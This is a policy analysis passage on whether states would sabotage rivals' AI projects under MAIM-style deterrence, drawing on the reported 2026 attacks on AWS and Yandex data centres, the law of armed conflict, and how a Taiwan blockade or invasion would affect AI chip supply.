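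The power-grid comparison is weaker than it looks because governments don't agree that training an AI model is hostile. Everyone can recognise a blackout and agrees that causing one is hostile, so the only uncertainty is how much damage would provoke a response. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that MAIM works only if the key decision-makers already believe in it, and that there is always someone who hasn't got the message. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials grasp the stakes, and point out that MAD would also have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right, but until attitudes change, a government hit by "mild" sabotage is likely to see it as an unprovoked attack.

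MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centres. Rivals could monitor these more easily, but the world would have to wait longer for some of AI's benefits. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), sets out both the limit and how it could be enforced. It would allow narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort, once diplomacy had failed, and require them to stop when the danger was over. Such a treaty would remove much of the ambiguity, but it could also lead a member to bomb a country that had never signed.

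### How much time does an attack buy?

Sabotage may only delay a rival. MIRI notes that developers monitor training closely and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong, while the owners of hardware under cyberattack can turn off the power before the damage spreads. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr add that giving up an AI programme leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to sabotage, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop.

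Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. If rivals threatened to attack a recursion in particular, the state might choose a less risky method. Defending its data centres would take resources from research. If it refused every demand for talks or inspection, its rivals would learn something about its intentions. This claim is more modest than the claim that MAIM deters bids for dominance, and easier to defend.

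They also compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme, which invites a look at the record of such attacks.

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, and the reactor never operated. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources to argue that the raid set off a secret weapons programme where none had existed. Iraq had to take a slower technical route, but ten years later it was close to having a nuclear weapon. Defenders of the raid respond that Saddam Hussein would have sought a bomb anyway and that the reactor could have given him plutonium sooner. Scholars have not agreed on how long the raid delayed Iraq, and some doubt that it reduced the danger at all.

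Stuxnet, a piece of malicious software widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium. According to MIRI, it probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have. The *New York Times* reported in 2012 that Obama administration officials estimated it had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by 18 months to two years, though other experts were sceptical. One of them, Ivanka Barzashka, argued in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) that the attack was neither very effective nor well timed.

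The estimates for June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, differ even more. President Trump claimed the American strikes had obliterated their targets. A leaked preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months. His inspectors could no longer verify the location of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

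Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann's *Attacking the Atom* (2011) examined attacks on nuclear facilities in war and peace and found that some delayed nuclear programmes, but that the effects were generally modest. Any such comparison is rough, because states choose which programmes to attack and nobody can observe how fast those programmes would otherwise have advanced. Still, there is little evidence that one round of attacks can end a determined state's programme, and Osirak suggests that an attack can lead a state to continue its work in secret.

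A short delay could matter more in AI than it did in these cases. In 2025 Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States. If sabotage had stopped American development for a year, China could have taken the lead, assuming its own data centres survived the American response. A state much further behind would still be behind a year later. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves suggest that Russia, with its weak AI industry, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. For any attacker, a delay only postpones the commitment problem unless the two governments use the time to negotiate.

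### Would the victim retaliate?

Wildeford and Delaney think that fear of retaliation might stop a state from carrying out its threat. They cite the 2018 American nuclear posture review, which said that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same policy to show that vague threats work. But if the American threat works, it protects American infrastructure, including data centres and the power stations that feed them, so the example supports MAIM's critics at least as much as MAIM.

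Hendrycks and Khoja answer more broadly that pursuing total dominance is the real aggression, and that sabotaging such a project would be self-defence. They also point out that MAIM, unlike MAD, doesn't rely on retaliation, because the attack itself disables the dangerous project. These arguments explain why Arden might attack, but they give Velm no reason to accept the damage. Velm may believe that its project is lawful, defensive or nowhere near superintelligence, and in the false-alarm example it would usually be right about the last point.

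Iran's behaviour shows how hard retaliation is to predict. The Washington Institute observes that forecasts of massive retaliation, heavy American casualties and an all-out war proved wrong in the June 2025 war. But when the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, Iran hit back much harder. *Iran’s Attacks on Digital Infrastructure* (Tony Blair Institute, 2026) recounts that it struck data centres, among other targets. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) counts at least 228 military structures or pieces of equipment that Iranian strikes damaged or destroyed across the Middle East. Iran's mild response in 2025 was thus a very poor guide to what it would do eight months later. Iran had no nuclear weapons, and a similar misjudgement about a country that has them could be more dangerous.

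Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, he thinks there is a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months. If that happened, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25% for the outcome that MAIM predicts. The same figures imply about a 17% chance that China attacks effectively and the United States refuses to back down. These are one analyst's guesses. A refusal needn't lead to war, but it is the most direct route from sabotage to war in his account.

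### Should data centres be easy to attack?

MAIM counterintuitively advises states to leave their AI projects exposed to attack. Mazarr argues that this reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. MAD kept the peace because neither side could strike first without suffering retaliation, whereas MAIM would rely on first strikes for enforcement. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that each disperse and harden its data centres and build spare capacity. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

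Hendrycks and Khoja fear that a secret, heavily fortified race would cause panic. Much of the disagreement over this depends on how suddenly superintelligence might arrive. Mazarr expects it to emerge through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, so that no single advance gives a country absolute power. If he is right, a state could leave a rival's data centres alone and concentrate on keeping up. But if AI that develops better AI could produce a decisive lead within months, fortifying data centres would rule out the milder forms of sabotage, and a frightened rival would have to choose between accepting the lead and attacking with much greater force.

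## What have attacks on data centres done so far?

Iran, Russia and Ukraine all attacked data centres in 2026. Their wars were not about AI, but the results give some idea of how well these buildings survive a strike, how quickly their owners recover, and how much the loss matters.

### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

The first strikes came on 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, first said that "objects" had hit a data centre in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and started a fire, according to Daily Sabah's *AWS flags power, connectivity issues in Bahrain, UAE amid strikes*. The site then lost power. AWS soon acknowledged that drones had directly hit two of its buildings in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. AWS's notices, which one of its customers copied into Securiti's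 *Major Service Disruption* (2026), give the most detailed account of the damage. The strikes damaged the structures and disrupted the power supply, and the water used to put out fires caused further damage. The notices don't mention cooling or soot.

AWS divides each of its cloud regions into availability zones, which are groups of one or more data centres. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the zones back one another up if one has a fire or a power cut. The drones disabled two of the UAE's three zones at once, and some services in the third faltered because they depended on the other two. Bahrain lost one zone in March and a second in April, which took the whole region offline. Customers lost the use of rented computers, storage and databases, and some banks had trouble operating.

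AWS's engineers first repaired what they could with software. Within about two days customers could save new files and retrieve them, but full access to older files had to wait for repairs to the buildings. AWS also stopped deleting old backups automatically and advised customers to move their work to other regions. By the end of April it had suspended billing and expected several more months of disruption, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026).

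On 15 September AWS gave up trying to restore data held only in its Bahrain region or only in one of its three UAE zones, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Most customers had already moved or had backups. AWS was still working on the rest of the UAE region and said it would give no further update on Bahrain until early 2027.

The March drones may not have caused all of this. On 21 July Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's main data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. *Iran's IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (Altawell, 2026) describes the claim as unverified. The Bahrain region had been offline since April, so the claim could not be checked by looking for a new outage. Official accounts from the Gulf also need some caution. DW reports that the investigative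 group Bellingcat found evidence that UAE authorities had repeatedly played down the effects of Iranian drone strikes.

### The exchange between Russia and Ukraine

Russia began a series of strikes on Ukrainian data centres in September, and Ukraine retaliated in October. CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026) relies mostly on the Russian defence ministry for its account of Russia's strikes, as does V102.ru's *ВС РФ поразили энергообъекты, цеха БПЛА и сухогруз в Чёрном море* for its report of a further strike. The dates of Ukraine's strikes come from Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026), and most of the details of the damage to Yandex's sites come from the tabloid Life.ru's *«Яндекс» перевёз три суперкомпьютера на новые площадки после атак на дата-центры*.

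| Date in 2026 | Attacker | Target | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Russia | De Novo, New-Telco and United DC data centres | Damage unknown |
| Late September | Russia | Vodafone and Omega Telecom data centres in Kyiv; the Parkovy telecommunications centre; an office of the mobile operator Kyivstar | Trouble at several internet and hosting providers after the last two strikes |
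| Early October | Russia | A UkrSibbank data centre in Kyiv | Damage unknown |
| 8 October | Ukraine | Yandex, Sasovo | A fire stopped the site |
| 9 October | Ukraine | Yandex, Kaluga | Several modules out of action |
| 11 October | Ukraine | Yandex, Vladimir | Yandex shut the whole site |
| 14 October | Ukraine | Sberbank, Balakovo | Damage unknown; the site was still under construction |
| 18 October | Ukraine | VK, Leningrad region | VK said its services kept running |
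| 2 December | Russia | A data centre in Dnipro | Damage unknown |
| Early December | Russia | A data centre in Vyshhorod, near Kyiv | Destroyed, according to Russia |

The strikes on Yandex did the most visible harm. Yandex runs Russia's main search engine, as well as taxis, maps, payments, food delivery and a cloud service that other companies rent. Its Kaluga site draws 63 megawatts and covers 1.4 million square feet, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*. Within four days Ukraine had hit three of Yandex's five or six data centres (press counts differ). UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers* cites a person familiar with Yandex's systems, who said the company could cope with losing one site, but losing two would cause serious problems and losing three could endanger its core services. As in the Gulf,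 the backup arrangements were better suited to accidents than to an enemy that could also hit the backups.

Russians had trouble paying in shops, calling taxis, ordering food and opening their photographs. Because many companies rented Yandex's servers, the failures spread to the online marketplace Wildberries, supermarket chains and an airport's website. Users in Kazakhstan, Serbia, Belarus and Armenia also reported outages. Taxi drivers took orders by phone and received addresses by text message.

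Yandex described the recovery in a broadcast on 2 December. Engineers restored payments and transfers first, then loans and transaction histories. The company's file-storage service kept copies of each file at different sites, but staff still spent several weeks rebuilding racks of drives and reassembling damaged files. By 30 November users could reach 99.99% of that data, and Yandex had confirmed no case in which every copy of a file was lost. Yandex opened a new zone for its cloud customers in 13 days, which normally takes months. Key services were not back until the end of October.

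Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) reports that Yandex recovered 97.16% of the data in its cloud but could not restore the other 2.84%, perhaps 100,000 terabytes. Yandex blamed "critical damage to equipment" and customers who had kept no backups on its platform. That explanation does not establish whether fire, water, soot or a loss of cooling caused most of the damage. Customers who had used Yandex's backup tools lost nothing. All these figures come from Yandex itself.

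Restoring a service is also much quicker than replacing its hardware, which experts quoted in the Russian press expected to take about six months. Yandex withdrew its revenue forecast for the year. It now switches on backups by default for new virtual machines, according to TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* (2026), and some Russian firms have looked into moving their data to Kazakhstan. On 2 November President Putin ordered commercial data-centre operators to reserve 10% of their capacity for services the state wants to keep running during attacks and internet shutdowns.

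Yandex restored its main services faster than Amazon did, but Amazon had less need to rebuild quickly on site because it could send AWS customers to its data centres in other countries.

### What happened to Yandex's supercomputers?

Two of the three sites also housed the supercomputers that Yandex uses to train AI models. Chervonenkis and Lyapunov were at Sasovo, and Galushkin was at Vladimir. All three supercomputers run on Nvidia A100 chips, which went on sale in 2020 and are now hard for Russia to buy because of American export controls.

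Shortly after the strikes, T-invariant, an independent Russian-language science publication, reported that all three machines might be out of service. In UA.News' summary of the investigation, a specialist warns that restoring systems of this size could be extremely difficult because of the cost and a worldwide shortage of chips and other components. On 26 October Yandex said the supercomputers were unharmed. According to CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА. Их разворачивают в новых локациях* (2026), they were being set up at new sites and would go back to training language models.

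These accounts conflict less than they seem to. T-invariant wrote that the machines "may" have failed, and its specialist was describing how hard repairs would be if they were needed. Computers can also be undamaged but unusable, and The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) reports that the machines were still offline when Yandex issued its statement and that the company gave no date for restarting them.

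There seems to be no independent evidence of the three machines' condition. The fire at Sasovo makes damage from smoke or water plausible. But if Yandex's statement is accurate, it removed the machines from both buildings within 15 days of the last strike, and it is unlikely to have reinstalled them if they were wrecked. The company also had customers and investors to reassure, which is a reason to treat its statement with caution. A place in the TOP500, the international ranking of supercomputers, doesn't show that a machine still works, because it can rest on a test that is years old. A new public test of all three would be much better evidence.

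### Effects on AI and on the fighting

The strikes had little effect on the most advanced AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, Connor Martin expects minimal consequences for the global race, because one Russian university estimates that Russia is three to five years behind the United States and China. By June 2026 Yandex's best supercomputer had already slipped to 101st in the world. Martin thinks the strikes will set back Russia's own AI work, mainly because the A100s would be hard to replace. But ten days after he wrote this, Yandex said the machines had survived, so that part of his argument is now uncertain.

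The attacks may also have set Russian AI back indirectly. When traffic falls in the evening, Yandex's system assigns some of the idle servers to training models overnight. If the company has fewer servers for users' requests during the day, it probably has fewer to spare at night, even if its supercomputers are undamaged. The 10% reserve takes up further capacity. In the Gulf, AWS's notices describe failures of ordinary cloud services and don't mention interrupted training.

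Effects on the fighting are even harder to find. President Zelensky suggested that automated Russian accounts on social media had become less active after the Yandex strikes, but others soon disputed this. Russia's defence ministry said that its targets had helped the Ukrainian army process intelligence and satellite images, but it didn't show that hitting them had hurt Ukraine's operations. An army that had lost an important system would try to hide the loss, so the lack of public evidence doesn't prove that the strikes were useless.

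Attacks on data centres have not persuaded anyone to stop fighting. Russia was still hitting data centres in December, two months after Ukraine retaliated, and Iran and the United States were exchanging fire again in July despite signing a memorandum in June to end their war. A country can also keep building data centres while under attack. Mohammed Soliman, an analyst at the Middle East Institute, told The National (2026) in June that Ukraine had doubled its data-centre capacity during the war, although he said this before Russia's autumn strikes.

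### Investment in the Gulf

Most construction in the Gulf has continued. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) found no broad stoppage on more than $100 billion of AI projects, though insurance has become much more expensive and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz has delayed some work. A Middle East Institute analysis concludes that Iran tried to frighten investors and failed. That may be too confident, because a company that has already started a building has good reason to finish it whatever it thinks of the risk.

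New tenants are a better test of the attacks' effect. OpenAI was due to occupy about a fifth of a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. In September, Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that more than a year after the announcement, nobody had signed a lease. OpenAI said it was making good progress in the UAE. The Washington Post's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* notes that the company had pulled back from other international sites as well, so the drones may not be the reason.

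The attacks have had a clearer influence on design. The UAE is considering spreading the Abu Dhabi campus across the country and putting some of it in underground or blast-resistant buildings, which would make the project more expensive. Mazarr recommends similar dispersal and hardening to the great powers.

Iran meanwhile renewed its threats in October, when the speaker of its parliament warned governments and companies in the region not to give money, land or energy to AI firms that helped attack Iran. The Gulf's access to chips is also uncertain. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) explains that the UAE's two main AI computing companies, G42 and Core42, can buy advanced American chips without an export licence only until 6 April 2027, unless they become American companies by then. If investment slows in 2027, it will therefore be hard to tell how much of the slowdown is due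 to the war.

### When is a data centre a lawful target?

Under the law of armed conflict, whether a data centre may be attacked depends on what it does. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, sets two conditions for attacking a building. The building must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying or disabling it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A data centre that processes an army's satellite images meets the first condition, but one that hosts only online shops and email does not. In case of doubt, the attacker must presume that a building normally used for civilian purposes is still civilian. Russia, Ukraine, the UAE and Bahrain have joined the protocol. The United States, Israel and Iran have not, but most lawyers think its main targeting rules bind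 every state.

Many data centres serve both soldiers and civilians. The usual view is that military use can make the whole building a lawful target, even if the army rents only a few racks. The attacker must still call off the attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. It must also take feasible precautions, such as choosing a weapon that does less damage.

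Suppose Velm's air force rents 5% of a data centre where a hospital network also keeps its records. An Arden missile might kill only two night guards, but some patients might also die if doctors could no longer see which drugs they were taking. Arden should count any such deaths that it could foresee. Failed payments and missing taxis, like those in Russia in October, would count for little or nothing, because the rule covers death, injury and damage to property but not inconvenience. Whether lost data counts is disputed. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, records the majority view of its experts that data is not an "object" in the legal sense, so erasing it would not in itself count as damage. The International Committee of the Red Cross has questioned that view.

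The justifications offered in 2026 vary in strength. Russia's targets probably met the first condition if its claims about intelligence work are true, but those claims are unverified. Asia Society reports that in March a US-Israeli missile hit the digital security centre of Sepah Bank in Tehran because of the bank's alleged links to the Iranian military. Such links could justify the strike only if the building itself contributed to military action. Ukraine could not justify the Yandex strikes as retaliation alone, because the protocol forbids reprisals against civilian property. Their legality depends on how the Russian military was using the sites, which public reports do not establish.

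It is less clear whether a centre that trains general-purpose AI is a lawful target. Its future models might help an army, and "purpose" can include intended future use, but delaying a model that may matter in two years is hardly a definite military advantage. The United States interprets the rules more broadly than most states and includes some industries that sustain an enemy's war effort, which would put more commercial AI sites at risk. These rules apply once a war has begun. A state that bombed a rival's training centre in peacetime would first have to justify using force at all, which the UN Charter allows only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval.

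### Larger sites in nuclear-armed states

Russia did not use its nuclear weapons when Ukraine hit its data centres. This is only mildly reassuring about what would happen if the United States or China struck the other's training centres. Such a strike would start a war, whereas Ukrainian drones had been hitting Russian refineries and airfields for years before the Yandex strikes. Ukraine also has no nuclear weapons, and Moscow had no reason to think that losing Yandex's servers would leave Russia defenceless.

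The physical damage from these attacks is also hard to extrapolate to larger sites. The part of the Abu Dhabi campus intended for OpenAI would draw about 16 times as much power as the Kaluga site. A few drones might disable only a small part of a site that size, or they might stop all of it by hitting a substation that every building shares. Ukraine and Iran were also attacking commercial buildings that were within drone range and designed for peacetime. The largest American and Chinese sites are much further from the other country's forces, and their governments would have more reason to defend them.

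The 2026 attacks also didn't show whether a strike could destroy a frontier model. The customers who lost data had kept it in one place, whereas a developer probably keeps copies of its model weights in more than one. The machines would be harder to save than the weights. Yandex says it moved three supercomputers in about two weeks, but few other buildings could supply enough electricity for the chips from a gigawatt site.

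## Would a war over Taiwan be a war over AI?

A country that lost its AI chips to an attack would have to buy replacements, and the company that makes nearly all of the best chips has most of its factories in Taiwan. China claims the island and hasn't ruled out taking it by force, and the United States might fight to defend it. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race makes such a war more likely, but the dispute between China and the United States over Taiwan began long before there was demand for AI chips.

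### How Taiwan came to make the best chips

The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), founded in 1987 with government backing, makes chips that other companies design. It sells no chips of its own design, so designers can trust it with their plans, and their combined orders pay for factories that few of them could afford alone. Its engineers learned from each generation of chips how to make the next with fewer defects, suppliers settled nearby, and rivals such as Intel fell behind. *Lights Out?* (Cancian, 2025) credits TSMC with more than 60% of the world's contract chipmaking and more than 90% of the most advanced chips. The research firm TrendForce put its share of contract chipmaking revenue at about 70% in mid-2025.

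Other countries control other steps. Nvidia and AMD design their AI chips mainly in the United States. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits. AI chips also need stacks of fast memory. Most of this memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and some from the American company Micron. The last step, advanced packaging, joins the processor and memory into one unit, and TSMC does most of this packaging in Taiwan. TSMC's factory in Arizona began producing advanced chips in late 2024, but in 2025 the AI chips made there still had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

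### What the wargames tested

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, has run wargames on an invasion and a blockade. Cancian and Heginbotham's *The First Battle of the Next War*, published in January 2023, describes the invasion game, which CSIS ran 24 times. It was set in 2026 and assumed that Taiwan would resist. In most runs the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the landing and Taiwan kept its autonomy, but the United States and its allies lost tens of thousands of troops, hundreds of aircraft and dozens of ships. China's losses were also heavy. According to the South China Morning Post, CSIS warned that the United States couldn't rely on a "Ukraine model" of sending weapons but no troops, and that the United States might suffer more in the long run than the defeated Chinese.

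The blockade game, published in 2025 and set in 2028, had 26 runs. CSIS staff played 21 of them, each lasting 20 simulated weeks, with the level of force on each side fixed in advance. Outside experts, including retired senior officers and former officials, played the other five and could escalate as they wished. Nobody from China took part. Every run assumed that Taiwan resisted and that nobody used nuclear weapons. CSIS named no winners, because a blockade succeeds only if the target gives in, and the designers could not know how much hardship Taiwan would bear.

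| China uses | Its opponents | Result in the base run |
|---|---|---|
| Coast guard and militia boarding ships | Taiwan, staying close to its own coast | Only 13% of merchant ships got through |
| Coast guard and militia boarding ships | Taiwan, attacking the boarders | Taiwan sank hundreds of Chinese vessels, and life was back to normal by week 14 |
| Submarines and mines | Taiwan alone | 2,256 dead on Taiwan's side and 206 on China's; electricity fell to a third of demand by week 10 |
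| Submarines and mines | Taiwan and American forces near the island | Full electricity from week 7 |
| All conventional forces | All American and allied conventional forces | 20,529 dead on the American and allied side and 13,515 on China's |

The death tolls are estimated from the crews of lost ships and aircraft, and exclude anyone killed on land. In two of the five free-play runs, the fighting grew into a general war, with American missiles hitting mainland China and Chinese missiles hitting Guam and Japan. In others, the players limited the violence.

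CSIS didn't design either game to test AI as a motive. The blockade scenario opens after Xi Jinping has decided to act, perhaps because of a long-held plan, pressure at home or a Taiwanese provocation. In the transcript of CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025), one of the designers says Xi has decided "for whatever reason". The games are useful for judging what a war might do to the chip factories, but they aren't evidence about why it would start.

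### A blockade

Finished chips are light and leave Taiwan by air, so the chip factories' main weakness in a blockade is their electricity supply. CSIS modelled a blockade in which no ship got through. Natural gas ran out in week 3, which cut electricity production to 73% of normal, but chipmakers kept working because the government gave them priority. When coal ran out in week 9, electricity production fell to 24% of normal and chipmaking almost stopped. If Taiwan stored two more weeks of fuel and rationed it well, chip production would halve in week 12 and most economic activity would stop in week 18.

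These dates may be optimistic. The model included Taiwan's last nuclear plant, which would have supplied about 6% of capacity but shut down in May 2025. It also assumed that the government would favour chipmakers, although the state power company, Taipower, says it gives them no priority (Taipei Times, 2026). That policy could change quickly in a crisis. The chip industry uses about a tenth of Taiwan's electricity, according to BISI's *China's Energy Diplomacy Toward Taiwan*, so the government could protect its supply for some time by cutting power to other users. Chipmakers would also need civilian flights to continue and permission to fly in hazardous chemicals and gases that normally come by sea.

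For the first few months, American AI companies could keep using the chips they already had. The shortage would affect new data centres first, as stocks ran down. Samsung and Intel could take some orders, but engineers usually need a year or more to rework a design for another company's factory. South Korea's memory makers would have fewer AI processors to make memory for, and carmakers and electronics firms in Japan and Europe would run short of ordinary chips.

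China might fare better at first. Its own factories make AI chips, though slower and fewer ones, and Beijing could exempt its own trade with Taiwan from the blockade. Cancian reports that the designers first expected China to cut off this trade, but trade experts then pointed out that China turns Taiwanese chips into cars and appliances worth much more than the chips. Taipei would have to decide whether to keep selling to China during the blockade.

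If American convoys broke the blockade within a few months, chip production could recover fairly quickly. If Taiwan gave in instead, China might gain control of undamaged factories. *Silicon Hegemon* (Collins and Erickson, 2023) considers whether China could take over the industry without invading. Even with undamaged factories, China would need foreign machines, spare parts and chemicals, which the United States and its allies could withhold.

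### An invasion

An invasion would probably stop the supply of new Taiwanese chips to everyone within days. The factories run around the clock, and a sudden power cut can ruin the chips in production. Engineers would flee, shelter or join the army, and foreign technicians would stop coming. The United States would lose its main source of AI chips, and China would lose Taiwan's ordinary chips and much of its own foreign trade.

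The effects in later years would depend on the condition of the factories as well as on who won. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave them inoperable because they rely on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. He had an obvious interest in discouraging an attack, but the factories do depend on those suppliers. If China won, it might keep some older production lines running with its own suppliers, but the most advanced lines would be much harder to run without ASML. If China lost, the foreign suppliers would presumably help to restart whatever had survived, though Taiwan would still have to repair its power grid and ports.

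### Destroying or disabling the factories

Someone might also wreck the chip factories on purpose. Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed in *Broken Nest* (2021) that Taiwan should threaten to destroy them if China invaded, so that conquest would cut off China's chip supply. Taiwan's defence minister said in 2023 that his forces wouldn't tolerate anyone blowing up the factories. Remotely disabling the factories' EUV machines may be a less drastic way to keep an invader from using them. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could do this. If the machines were otherwise undamaged, the companies could presumably switch them back on after the war.

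China, too, might want to stop Taiwan's chip factories, if its aim was to slow American AI development. It could do so by bombing the power grid rather than the factories. Existing chips would still work, so the United States would keep its lead in installed compute for a while. But it would have trouble adding more, while China could continue to add its own.

Physical destruction would have the longest-lasting effects. *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* (2021), by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, estimated that replacing Taiwan's contract chip factories elsewhere would take at least three years and $350 billion. Cancian says that building comparable factories could take a decade. Three years is probably too short for the most advanced production. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and took more than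 four years to start volume production, even with its Taiwanese engineers and suppliers available to help. After a war, every country would be ordering the same machines at once, and ASML sold only 44 EUV machines in 2024. New factories also waste many chips until their engineers learn to reduce defects. Some production would return within a few years, but a full recovery would probably take much longer than three.

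### The cost to the world economy

Estimates of the wider economic damage depend mostly on how violent the conflict becomes. According to Cancian, the Rhodium Group estimated that a year-long blockade without lethal force would cost at least $2 trillion. Bloomberg estimated $5 trillion for a blockade that the United States answered with sanctions, and $10 trillion a year for a war in which American forces fought. The CSIS report, extrapolating from a 2016 RAND study, suggests that a long and severe war could cost as much as 15% of the world's annual output. Taiwan would suffer most. If the United States intervened, China would probably have the second-largest losses, several times America's.

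These estimates date from 2016 to 2024, so they leave out most of the recent growth in spending on AI. They also capture lost demand better than shortages of parts, which many economic models handle poorly. A factory that lacks one cheap chip may be unable to finish an expensive product.

### Would China fight for the chips?

Many Taiwanese hope that their chip industry, or "silicon shield", will deter an attack, because losing the chips would hurt China badly and other countries would want to protect their supply. China hasn't attacked, but that is weak evidence that the shield works. At the CSIS launch, Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, complained that people often credit their own policies for preventing a war without investigating why it didn't happen.

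China might also be tempted to seize the factories, but conquest looks like a poor way to get chips, since China probably couldn't run the factories afterwards. Denying the chips to the United States would be easier, and would make sense for a government that cared more about narrowing the American lead in AI than about its own economic losses.

Sovereignty explains China's past behaviour better than either argument. The Communist Party has claimed Taiwan since 1949, 38 years before TSMC existed. *How China Could Blockade Taiwan* describes Chinese leaders as determined to prevent the island's permanent separation. China held threatening drills after three disputes about Taiwan's status: the Taiwanese president's visit to the United States in 1995, a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, in 2022, and President Lai Ching-te's first National Day speech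 in 2024. Lonnie Henley, a former American defence intelligence officer whom Cancian quotes, expects China to attack if it concludes that peaceful unification has become impossible, even though attacking would do China enormous harm.

AI could matter more to the American decision to fight. American interest in Taiwan also predates the chip industry's importance, since the Taiwan Relations Act dates from 1979. But the Act doesn't oblige the United States to defend the island, and a president whose country depended on TSMC would have a stronger reason to intervene. New factories in Arizona will weaken that reason if they can eventually do every step of chipmaking, including packaging.

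### How export controls change the incentive

The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. Chinese companies could still rent the chips abroad. *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) reports that they trained models in data centres in places such as Malaysia and Thailand.

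A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that gives companies based in China or certain other countries access to more than a set amount of compute, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The limit is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence. The rule affects TSMC directly too, because chipmakers and packagers need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the designer has American approval or authorisation (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). Officials will consider licences for the data centres case by case, so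 the rule isn't a complete ban.

These controls weaken the silicon shield for AI, because China loses less when Taiwan stops making chips that China can't use. Suppose, with invented figures, that the United States has 20 units of compute and adds 10 a year from Taiwan. China has 5 and adds 3 a year, 2 from its own factories and 1 by renting Taiwanese-made chips abroad. After three years of peace, the United States leads by 50 to 14, or about 3.6 to 1. If Taiwan's factories stop at the start, it leads by only 20 to 11, or 1.8 to 1. If export controls also end China's renting, the peacetime lead grows to 50 to 11, or about 4.5 to 1, but the wartime lead stays at 1.8 to 1. The controls therefore increase how much China gains, relative to the United States, from stopping the factories.

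The example assumes that Chinese factories would keep working through a war, although they need imported parts and American forces might attack them. It also counts only AI compute, but China would still lose Taiwan's ordinary chips and much of its own foreign trade. Over time, the controls give China more reason to develop its own chip industry, which would further reduce its dependence on Taiwan.

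China's first response to the November rule was diplomatic. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but Xi gave President Trump an unusually warm welcome in Shenzhen the same week, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. China can also restrict exports of rare earths and other critical minerals, which would hurt the United States at far less risk than a blockade.

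If Chinese leaders thought that an American superintelligence was close and would leave their country defenceless, the preventive-war logic described earlier would give them a reason to stop TSMC's factories even if Taiwan's status hadn't changed. There is little public sign that they think this way. If they did, sharing chips or limiting American AI development might remove that reason for war, but the dispute over who governs Taiwan would remain.

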